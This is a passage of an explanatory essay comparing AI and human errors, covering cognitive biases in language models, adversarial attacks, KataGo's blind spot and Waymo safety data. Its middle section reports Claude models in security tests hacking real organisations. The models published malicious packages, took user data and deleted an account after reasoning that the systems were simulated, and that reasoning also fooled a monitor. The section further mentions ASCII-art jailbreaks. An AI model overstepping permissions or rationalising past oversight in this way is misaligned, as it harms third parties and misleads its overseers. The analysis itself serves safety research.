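*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found something similar in models that stood in for individual people. The models were supposed to answer as those people would, but all except one reversed the human tendency to keep paying for something because they had already spent money on it. The models also outdid people at a simple guessing problem. Suppose that a light is green 70% of the time and red otherwise. Someone who always guesses green will be right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess green about 70% of the time, which makes them right only

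0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of the time. In the study's version of this problem, every model chose the best strategy, compared with 30% of people.

AI models do not consistently move from human-like errors to better judgement as they advance. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that among models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, the larger and more advanced ones gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. It suggests that training on human feedback is part of the reason. These models are now several generations old, but developers still train on human feedback, so newer models might show the same effect.

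Longer reasoning does not reliably remove biases either. If biases come from saving computation, a model that reasons for longer should be less biased, but Kraishan found no model whose biases reliably shrank with longer reasoning. The test was weaker than he had planned because the models did not use all the reasoning they were allowed. Claude could have used 8,192 tokens but averaged about 620, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120. Telling the models to restate the numbers in the question did reduce the effect of an irrelevant number on their answers in all five scenarios, though five is too few to be sure. Extra effort also reduced oversimplification in the study by LeGris and colleagues, perhaps because a solver can check a puzzle rule against the examples but has nothing to check a business estimate against.

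### Believable conclusions and bad arguments

People also find it hard to judge an argument separately from its conclusion. They often accept arguments such as "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since many things that aren't flowers need water. People also often reject valid arguments whose conclusions are absurd. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes several studies from 2024 and 2025 that found the same tendency in language models.

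Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 160 arguments to 14 models. In 82 of them, logic and believability supported the same verdict, and in the other 78 they conflicted. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate on the first group. The difference was 47 points for a small Llama model and less than 2 points for each of the four most accurate models. Two models did better on the second group.

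These differences partly reflect how the arguments were grouped rather than belief. Many of the arguments used nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues grouped conclusions about blargs and zimons with unbelievable ones. As a result, 58 of the 76 valid arguments were in the group where logic and belief were supposed to conflict. A program that rejected every argument without reading it would get 64 of the 82 easy cases right (78%) but only 20 of the 78 conflicting cases (26%), so it would seem to have a belief bias of 52 points.

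The small Llama model was close to such a program, since it rejected about 84% of the valid arguments. The two models with reversed scores tended to accept arguments, which pushes the measure the other way. The results for the four best models are easier to interpret. They got at least 97% right even when logic and belief conflicted, so they can't have had much belief bias on this test. Poddar and colleagues didn't test people, but human studies have firmly established the bias, and the best models of 2025 seem largely free of it on simple arguments like these.

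### Altered pictures and easy questions

Image classifiers can fail where people succeed. Researchers can calculate changes to a photograph, too small for most people to notice, that make a classifier confidently mislabel it. United Nations University also describes chatbots that refused a dangerous request in plain words but answered it when the words appeared as a pattern of typed symbols. Developers may have fixed this since, but the trick is very unlikely to work on a person who could read the pattern.

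When people barely notice a distortion, they make too few errors to reveal much about whether they and machines fail on the same pictures. Heavier distortion allows a better comparison because both then find some pictures hard. *LAION-C* (2025) used distortions chosen to differ from what models would have seen in training, and found κ values of 0.15–0.45 between models and people. Klein and colleagues re-examined older results from 52 models and 17 kinds of distortion. They concluded that people and machines probably fail on different images, but that many of the reported differences between models could be noise.

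The errors of some newer models have come much closer to people's. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 vision models on 80 silhouettes and compared their errors with those of ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, and most of these matched people's errors less well than people matched one another's. But four of the most accurate models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, reached the same κ with people as people had with one another. With only 80 pictures and 45 models, luck may have helped some of the four. Even so, greater accuracy evidently need not make a model's errors less human, though it did in the everyday scenes.

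Athreya and Malladi also tested models on choosing the odd one out from three objects, which people usually find easy. None of the seven small open models did reliably better than guessing, but many of the larger commercial models did well. Even the small GPT-5-Nano beat the best specialised image-recognition system. This failure therefore seems to be limited to small models rather than shared by machines in general.

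Other failures on easy questions may be harder to remove. DeepSeek, for example, miscounts letters, which it receives in chunks. The weak correlation in the puzzle study also means a model can fail puzzles most people solve while succeeding on ones most people fail.

### Whether machines copied their mistakes from us

Models may resemble people only because they learned from human writing. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023) made an early version of this argument after comparing GPT models with people on 61 problems. Copying is clearly part of why models repeat myths. It is less clear how much else it explains, partly because "copying" could mean several things.

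A model might have memorised the answers to well-known tests. *Humans in Humans Out* changed some of its problems for this reason. But memorisation can make models look less human, because the pages that discuss the Linda problem usually explain the right answer. Jev made the human mistake only when the question was unfamiliar.

A model might instead have learned which words tend to occur together. Studdiford and Lupyan allowed for this by measuring how common the phrases in each question were, and how improbable its wording was according to GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. The models' answers still helped to predict which questions people would get wrong, so simple word patterns were not the whole explanation. Copying is an even less plausible explanation of the puzzle errors, because ordinary text contains very few wrongly coloured grids.

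The reversed biases also don't look like copies of human choices, but they could still have a human source, because people write advice against common mistakes. For example, a model that had read many warnings against throwing good money after bad might become too quick to abandon a project. This explanation is only a guess.

A machine that learns from people does not always make mistakes like theirs. Two systems in Athreya and Malladi's study, CLIP and SigLIP, learned by matching images with text. CLIP was about as accurate as people, and its errors matched theirs almost as well as people's errors matched one another's. SigLIP was more accurate than people, but its errors had little in common with theirs.

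A copied mistake might still be a human sort of mistake. Most teachers who believe in learning styles presumably got the idea from colleagues, courses or books. If copied mistakes did not count as human, many of our own false beliefs would not count either.

### The same behaviour from different causes

People and machines could also make similar errors for different reasons. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked 160 people and six models for the plurals of invented words such as "sottle", which the models could not have memorised. The models were about as accurate as people, but they did better in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek. The researchers concluded that the models' accuracy depended on how much text they had been trained on in each language rather than on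 how complicated its grammar was.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems, because the two explanations differ only in how they rank Catalan and Greek. If performance depends on complexity, the models should do best in English, followed by Spanish, Catalan and Greek. If it depends on the number of speakers, Greek should come before Catalan. Even that comparison is uncertain because, as Pantelidou and colleagues note, Catalan is unusually well represented online for its number of speakers.

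Researchers can investigate causes more directly by looking inside a model. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes work by Kim and colleagues, which found that models learn general methods of logical inference, but these are mixed up with their knowledge of the world. This would explain why believable conclusions influence models.

Studdiford and Lupyan looked for something similar in their everyday scenes by examining attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information from earlier words to later ones. For example, suppose a painting is north of someone who then turns around, and the question is where the painting is now. Changing "north" to "south" should change the answer, but changing the painting to a mountain should not. Some heads affected the answer mainly when the researchers changed the relation, such as "north", and others mainly when they changed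 the object.

The researchers then switched off heads of each kind. As they switched off those that responded to the objects, the model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off those that responded to the relations made less difference than switching off heads at random. Both results held on average across 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan take this to mean that the models resemble people because they match familiar patterns, and that people probably reason about everyday scenes in the same way.

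This conclusion has better support for the models than for people. Even in the models, switching off the heads that responded to objects also reduced accuracy more than the alternatives did, so some of the lost likeness may have come from general damage. People's answers also change with irrelevant details, and the models' internal states help to predict those answers. We would expect both findings if people matched patterns too, but people who reasoned from a general picture of the world and applied it carelessly might give much the same answers, and researchers can't test the two explanations by switching off the corresponding parts of a person's brain.

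## Whether mistakes limit the harm an AI can do

A mistake can prevent a machine from doing harm or cause it to do harm. Some of the best evidence comes from 2026, when several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during what Anthropic had told them was a simulation.

### The Claude incidents

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests the model's hacking skills with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of secret information on another machine. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises in question around fictional businesses. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the secret, and the models ran without the filters that block hacking in the released products.

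Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three incidents. Anthropic found a fourth in August and published a reassessment on 9 September, after searching about 481 million transcripts and finding no others as serious. The four incidents consist of seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems ran the software, and the model used one of them to get into a security company's live database. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it decided that the internet was fake. It did not recognise the genuine authorities that certified its connections,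 and it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that they were staged.

A model's weights stay fixed after training, so its idea of the current year can lag behind the calendar, which makes the reasoning about the date less strange. In one of Anthropic's later tests, a model argued that certificates on the real internet would carry dates in 2025. Mythos 5 also explained away later evidence, taking the automated security scanners that installed its package for scripted characters in the exercise. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but Mythos 5 kept going and was preparing another when the session ran out of time.

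An unreleased research model made more effort to check. Its assigned machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while looking for it the model reached the internet and reasoned at length about whether the internet was real. One security certificate exactly matched a genuine one, but some replies seemed to arrive impossibly fast, and a well-known public data store was missing. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet, dated in the future. It then assumed nearby machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one. About 600 actions after reaching its conclusion, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company outside the exercise and stopped.

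In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret where it was supposed to look and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In its reasoning, it called the company's website and users real, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site. The fact that the company was real did not make it stop in any of the four runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user data, deleted an account and carried on until the site stopped responding.

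The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that this made the task impossible and tried to quit. The quit command failed because of another misconfiguration, and the model tried seven more times later in the run. In the meantime it entered an unrelated organisation's system and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it ran out of tokens. The model never described the environment as a simulation in its reasoning, but it treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of the passages and raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody else in only 1%.

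### What the models took to be true

Mythos 5 and the research model were wrong, at least in their stated reasoning, about whether the systems were real. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but was wrong about having permission, and the early Opus 4.6 was wrong about whose machines it had entered. In July, Anthropic largely accepted what the models said. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had acted on a false belief that was arguably reasonable. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said.

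The assessment changed partly because of replays, in which researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, sometimes after altering the evidence. If a false belief was guiding the behaviour, correcting the belief should change the behaviour.

Opus 4.7 comes closest to passing this test. In replays from the original transcript, it acted against the real company 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed an established business made no real difference (67%), as expected, because the model already knew that the company was real. Adding a notice that forbade access reduced the figure to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. So the mistake about permission mattered, but it was hardly a considered belief. The model raised the question of permission in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays,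 and when researchers asked who had authorised its actions, it conceded every time that they were not permitted.

The research model's behaviour also depended on what it took to be real. If researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, it backed off every time, and if they inserted one saying that the internet was simulated, it never did. But when they simply replayed the moment at which it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In July, Anthropic had mentioned the original decision to stop as a cautiously hopeful sign about newer models. It now looks like luck. If every stretch of ten actions gave the model a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, its chance of stopping within 200 actions would be

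1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 68%

If a model that carries on once tends to carry on again, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know whether models have this tendency.

A false belief explains much less of what Mythos 5 did. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. In the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly reached that judgment only 1% of the time. The researchers then replayed the run, adding signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside its assigned environment about 45% of the time with or without these signs. A line stating that the registry's host was on the public internet did stop it from publishing there, though in 22%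 of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

Even the belief that the model professed would not have justified what it did. Asked how likely it was that its target was real, it answered 5%, and when the questioner asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2%. Suppose that completing a simulated exercise is worth *B* and attacking a real stranger does harm *H*. At 5%, going on is worthwhile only if

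0.95 × *B* > 0.05 × *H*

or in other words if the harm is less than 19 times the value of completing the exercise. Few people would put the value of one more test result that high. The model was therefore wrong about the facts and also far too willing to take a risk. Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness.

The bias grew as the run went on. Soon after settling on its plan, Mythos 5 admitted in up to 88% of its answers to researchers that it might be affecting real systems, but by the time it published the package it almost never did. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped it in 90% of replays when given immediately before its next step, and in 40% when given three turns earlier. In Kraishan's business scenarios, models tended to abandon projects too readily, but those were single questions, and a model may behave differently after hundreds of its own actions.

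It is harder to say whether the model was deceiving itself or anyone else. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations into words. In 19% of the steps where the model called the environment simulated, the tool's output also suggested that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the output can contain fabrications.

The bias may come partly from training. Many of Anthropic's training tasks are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on some tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task was impossible. It released a version trained without them, which its staff found more usable, and now considers that a mistake. A later experiment supports this view. A copy trained on more such tasks scored 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a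 ten-point scale where 1 is best. But Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

### Other evidence about the incidents

People's mistakes made all four incidents possible. Anthropic and Irregular left the internet connection open, the prompts set no limits, and in one case the quit command failed. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended.

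A fifth case suggests that the misconfiguration is not the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access when the model took unauthorised actions there. According to TecnoAndroid's Italian news report *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, the model failed at its assigned task, looked for a solution elsewhere and tried unsuccessfully to get harmful code into a real software project. In follow-up tests, the institute told the model that a real person was on the other side, and the rate of attacks did not fall. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that an unambiguous statement stopped the model from publishing its package. The wording or the set-up may account for the difference, but evidently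 one cannot count on a plain correction to stop the model.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic's use of AI in research is separate from this investigation. The findings above are Anthropic's own, and language models did much of the grading behind them.

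The false reasoning also misled the automated monitor that Anthropic ran on the transcripts. The monitor is a language model that reads a model's reasoning and actions and is supposed to flag dangerous actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

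Later models behave better in tests. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened barrier. A model could solve most of them only by going outside the barrier. Mythos 5 used logins or files from outside in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

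But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. A model that suspects a test might behave well because of it, or it might treat the suspicion as permission to behave badly, as Mythos 5 did.

### A Go champion's blind spot

Even if an AI's mistakes do not stop it by themselves, people might be able to exploit them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go far better than any human. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won without playing Go well, by using odd strategies that led KataGo into serious blunders but would not fool a human amateur.

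Human experts could learn the attack and beat superhuman programs consistently without help from a computer. It also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. Wang and colleagues then tested versions of KataGo that had been trained to resist the attack, and found that the central weakness remained.

KataGo shows that a machine can be superb at something and still make absurd mistakes at it. This counts somewhat against Loosemore's claim that a machine that reasoned badly about its own goal could never have become superintelligent. However, KataGo plays only Go, and Loosemore was writing about a general intelligence.

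It also offers some hope to people who might have to stop a dangerous AI, because a program stronger than any human had a weakness that humans could learn to exploit and that further training did not easily remove. But the researchers had advantages that may be missing outside a board game. They could play KataGo as often as they liked, learn from every defeat, and lose without hurting anybody. The 97% describes adversaries that had already had this practice, so we can't infer from it how someone would fare on a first and only attempt. The rules of Go also required KataGo to let its opponent make strange moves, but an AI trying to avoid shutdown would not be bound by such rules.

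Anyone planning to use a blind spot to stop an AI would therefore need to find it in advance, probably by practising on a copy. They would then have to leave it unrepaired, even though criminals could also find it. If the same fault lets an engineer halt a bank's software and a thief empty its accounts, it isn't worth keeping for emergencies. Switching to a rival's product might not help either, since the attack on KataGo also worked on other programs.

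KataGo still beats almost everyone who plays it normally, so a weakness like this protects only people who know how to exploit it.

### Whether failures will look like accidents

KataGo's opponents can exploit its blunders because the blunders are repeatable. Nobody can exploit a random error in the same way, but a random error does not carry an AI steadily towards a goal either. Hägele and colleagues asked which kind of error will dominate as AI systems become more capable. Having split a model's error into bias and variance, they calculated the share that is random:

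random share = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

They call this share "error-incoherence". The kitchen scale that alternated between 104 and 116 grams, for example, has a random share of 36 ÷ 136, or 26%.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers asked the model how likely each option was to be right and measured its error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct one. If a question has two options and the model assigns a 90% probability to the correct one on one attempt and 10% on the next, its errors are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. That average consists of 0.69 of bias and 0.51 of variance, so about 42% of the error is random. A model that assigned the correct option a 30% probability every time would have the same average error, but all of it would be bias.

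The tests included difficult science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about safety. The models were Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which now have successors. In all of these tests, randomness accounted for a larger share of the error on questions that the models reasoned about for longer.

Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each science question into longer and shorter ones, and split the attempts at programming tasks by the number of actions the model took. The longer attempts were about as successful as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more random. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes the randomness, because whatever makes the errors random may also make the attempts longer. Allowing the models to reason for longer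 slightly reduced the random share of error for every model except Sonnet 4.

Model size had mixed effects. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less random on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed as random or became more so, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (random error). They seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

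From these results, Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI systems will sometimes misbehave unpredictably, causing something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They reason that making a system act steadily towards any fixed goal takes considerable effort, and that random deviations accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced the random part of the errors, as expected, but this method doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

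### How far the inference reaches

A rising random share may be only a sign of improvement, so it is not necessarily alarming, or reassuring to anyone who fears a purposeful machine. For the programming tasks, the error was the squared distance from passing every test. If an agent passes one test with probability *q*, its squared bias on that test is (1 − *q*)², its variance is *q*(1 − *q*) and its total error is 1 − *q*. The random share is therefore *q*, which means that an agent that always fails counts as perfectly coherent. If an agent's pass rate rises from 10% to 50%, its total error falls from 0.9 to 0.5, while the random share of that error rises from 10% to 50%.

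The multiple-choice measure can behave in the same way. A model that always gave the correct option a probability of 10% would have an error of 2.30, all of it bias. A model that varied between 10% and 90% would have about half the error, but a random share of 42%. Some of the growing randomness on hard questions may therefore come from models now getting them right some of the time. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a better model can have a higher random share. The objection is weaker against their comparison of long and short attempts, where the scores were similar.

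The tests also left out the kind of failure that people concerned about misaligned goals worry about most. Every task had a well-defined target, and the researchers thought the training had not rewarded the models for aiming at anything else. They acknowledge that where developers do reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias might dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. For example, a more capable version of the video service's program would more reliably choose whatever kept people watching.

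A system can also act randomly while pursuing a steady aim. A burglar who tries the door on Monday and a window on Tuesday is behaving inconsistently, but he wants the same thing on both nights. To detect a purpose, researchers would have to look at where the varied actions lead, and answers to a set of exam questions don't lead to any particular outcome.

The Claude incidents allow a rough comparison with longer tasks. When researchers replayed the research model's deliberation about whether the internet was real, it wrongly concluded in 75% of replays that the internet was simulated. By the scoring used for the programming tests, only 25% of that error is random. This is one decision in one run, but the error favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. The longer runs didn't look random either. Mythos 5 followed a single plan for more than 1,300 actions before it published its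 package.

Anthropic found no sign of any aim beyond the assigned task, so the incidents were also not the steady pursuit of a wrong goal in the usual sense. The harm was accidental in that it served no purpose of the model's own, but the behaviour that caused it was persistent and well organised. The incidents therefore do not clearly fit either category, accident or pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Which harms error prevents

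In all four accounts, the model fails to find the secret it was looking for. The models' mistakes kept them from succeeding at the exercise but did not protect the people whose systems they entered. Mistakes protect better against harms that depend on a plan succeeding than against harms done while carrying it out.

Even a plan that has to succeed may survive many errors if the machine can try again. Take the twenty-step plan that had only about a 12% chance of success when a single failure ruined it. If the machine can try each step up to three times, a step fails only when all three attempts do, which at a 10% failure rate happens 0.1% of the time. The whole plan then has a chance of

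0.999²⁰ ≈ 98%

Mythos 5 had this advantage. It ran into one obstacle after another, but its failures only delayed it, and it kept trying until it found a way to publish. Deutsch expected a mind forced into a single fixed purpose to be bad at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, but this model was good enough at it to do damage. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the intrusions.

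An AI's mistakes protect people more when a single failure can end its attempt for good, either by destroying something it needs or by alerting people who can stop it. Seizing power against organised resistance would probably involve many points where this could happen, and an AI that made frequent mistakes would be likely to fail at one of them. Mistakes are likely to give much less protection when an AI works unobserved, can easily try again or does harm at the first step.

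Error causes harm most directly when a machine's restraint depends on getting the facts right. Mythos 5 had reasoned correctly that the attack would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was not on the real internet. A model with the same rule and a more accurate view of its situation would have done less harm. Greater accuracy would make a machine with a misaligned goal and no such rule more harmful.

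## Whether people are a fair yardstick and can catch a machine's mistakes

An error rate means little unless we compare it with that of whoever would otherwise do the work. If nurses get 5% of doses wrong, a program that gets 2% wrong makes fewer mistakes, but it may still do more harm if its mistakes are harder to catch or happen all at once.

### The case for judging machines by people

People often get things wrong that they know perfectly well how to do. Raymond Panko, an American researcher on spreadsheet errors, has compiled dozens of studies of how often people err at simple but not trivial tasks. The estimate for multiplying five-digit numbers is about 1.5%. If someone does 100 calculations with that chance of error in each, the chance that all of them are right is only

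0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

Error rates can stay high even when people double-check. People also made many mistakes about the brain myths and everyday scenes described earlier.

People who understand multiplication still make mistakes in it, so an error alone doesn't prove a lack of understanding. Critics sometimes cite a wrong birthday or sum as proof that a language model understands nothing, but they would need to show that its errors differ from ours in some way, such as in their cause.

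The practical argument is stronger. Somebody has to drive the car or calculate the dose. If we reject a machine for being imperfect, a fallible person will do it instead. If a program has a 2% error rate and nurses have a 5% error rate, a hospital that turns down the program is choosing the higher rate. The patients harmed by that choice are easy to overlook because nobody reports an ordinary nursing error as a failure to use software.

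### Counting crashes on both sides

Driverless cars are a good test of this argument because there are crash counts for both the cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. It reports a 95% reduction in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, with about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

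The counts include every crash in which a Waymo was involved, whoever was at fault. They vary a good deal by type:

| Crashes with an injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

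The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes, and many of those were probably other drivers running into a Waymo.

The "expected" column is an estimate that Waymo calculated from police records of crashes in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo also raised the human injury figure, because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The overall conclusion doesn't depend on the correction, because the figure for serious injuries doesn't include it.

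Because Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American car insurers' research body, made its own comparison, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have had to report trivial scrapes that human drivers would never mention, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable driver would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries. In Austin its crash rate was 4% higher than theirs, but the sample was small.

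The studies disagree most about San Francisco. The IIHS found 35% fewer crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. They measured different things, but the choice of benchmark probably matters too. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while its own cars' rates are 0.67 and 0.86. Most of the difference between its results for the two cities therefore comes from the human benchmark.

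### Which person to compare with

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, half asleep or reading their messages. It is the right comparison for estimating what would happen if Waymos replaced a random sample of present traffic. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober, attentive driver needs a comparison with attentive drivers, which is hard to make because nobody records how many miles they drive. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, adds that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes at low speed are usually less severe whoever is driving. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) describes other critics, who say that comparing new cars full of sensors with old ones mainly shows the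 value of automatic braking.

A collision in January 2026 shows how much a machine's rating can depend on which human driver it is compared with. A child ran out from behind a double-parked car near her school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement in which Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her, and that on its own model an attentive person would have hit her at about 14. That comparison starts when the child appears, but a careful parent who saw children, a crossing guard and a blocked view might already have been driving at 10. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation that covers how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

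A crash rate per mile also doesn't show how many miles are driven. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) points out that traffic injuries in San Francisco did not fall between 2023 and 2025, and that cheap driverless rides may draw people away from public transport, which is safer than any car. The city-wide count is weak evidence about Waymo, whose cars do only a small part of the driving there. The worry about extra miles is sound in principle, but on Waymo's figures, its fleet would have to drive about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before it was in as many injury crashes. Someone who would otherwise have taken a bus replaces no human-driven miles, so for that passenger any crash risk is extra.

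None of these objections overturns the main finding that Waymo's cars injure people much less often per mile than human drivers do on the kinds of street where Waymo operates. The cars have not yet driven enough miles to allow a comparison of deaths alone, and the comparisons cover only collisions. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, complains that rare situations and traffic jams can get too little weight in such totals.

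### When the whole fleet fails

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights there went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a person at a remote centre to confirm its decision. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up.

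Just over 800 cars entered the affected area. The Voice, a San Francisco publication, reports that Waymo's data record 1,593 stoppages, and city officials said each lasted at least two minutes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. Stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that, in at least one case, emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes before they reached anyone at the company.

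Asking a person is a sensible precaution when one car is unsure, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. It failed here because the same event that confused hundreds of cars at once also overwhelmed the people they relied on for help. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 dispatchers are on duty for the whole fleet at any time. As an illustration with invented request rates, suppose that each car in a fleet of 2,500 normally asks for help once every two hours, and that each answer takes a minute. The dispatchers would get about 21 requests a minute, which 70 people can easily handle. If 800 of the cars start asking every five minutes, they alone make 160 requests a minute, and the queue grows until those cars stop asking.

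Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blames the rules instead. He told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators had required one. If he is right, the cause was different but still common to every car.

Software can produce the same pattern without any outside emergency. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped until it has finished loading. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car would then stop for a school bus, wrongly conclude that it was in the bus's way, and drive on to clear the road. All 3,067 cars in the fleet had the fault. Nothing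 in them had broken, so in Turing's terms this was an error of conclusion. The report lists 12 citations and no collisions.

Human drivers set a poor standard for safety around school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS that human drivers commit more than 10,000 violations a year around Austin's school buses, and that he was confident Waymo's cars did better. The Austin school district had recorded about two dozen violations by Waymos. These totals don't show which is safer, because human drivers far outnumber Waymos in Austin.

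One advantage of a shared fault is that the company can correct it everywhere. Waymo updated all 3,067 cars in twelve days, and nobody could retrain 3,067 drivers that fast. But Waymos went on passing school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came afterwards. The period after the correction was longer than the two months before it, so the rate may still have fallen. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

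### How an average hides a bad day

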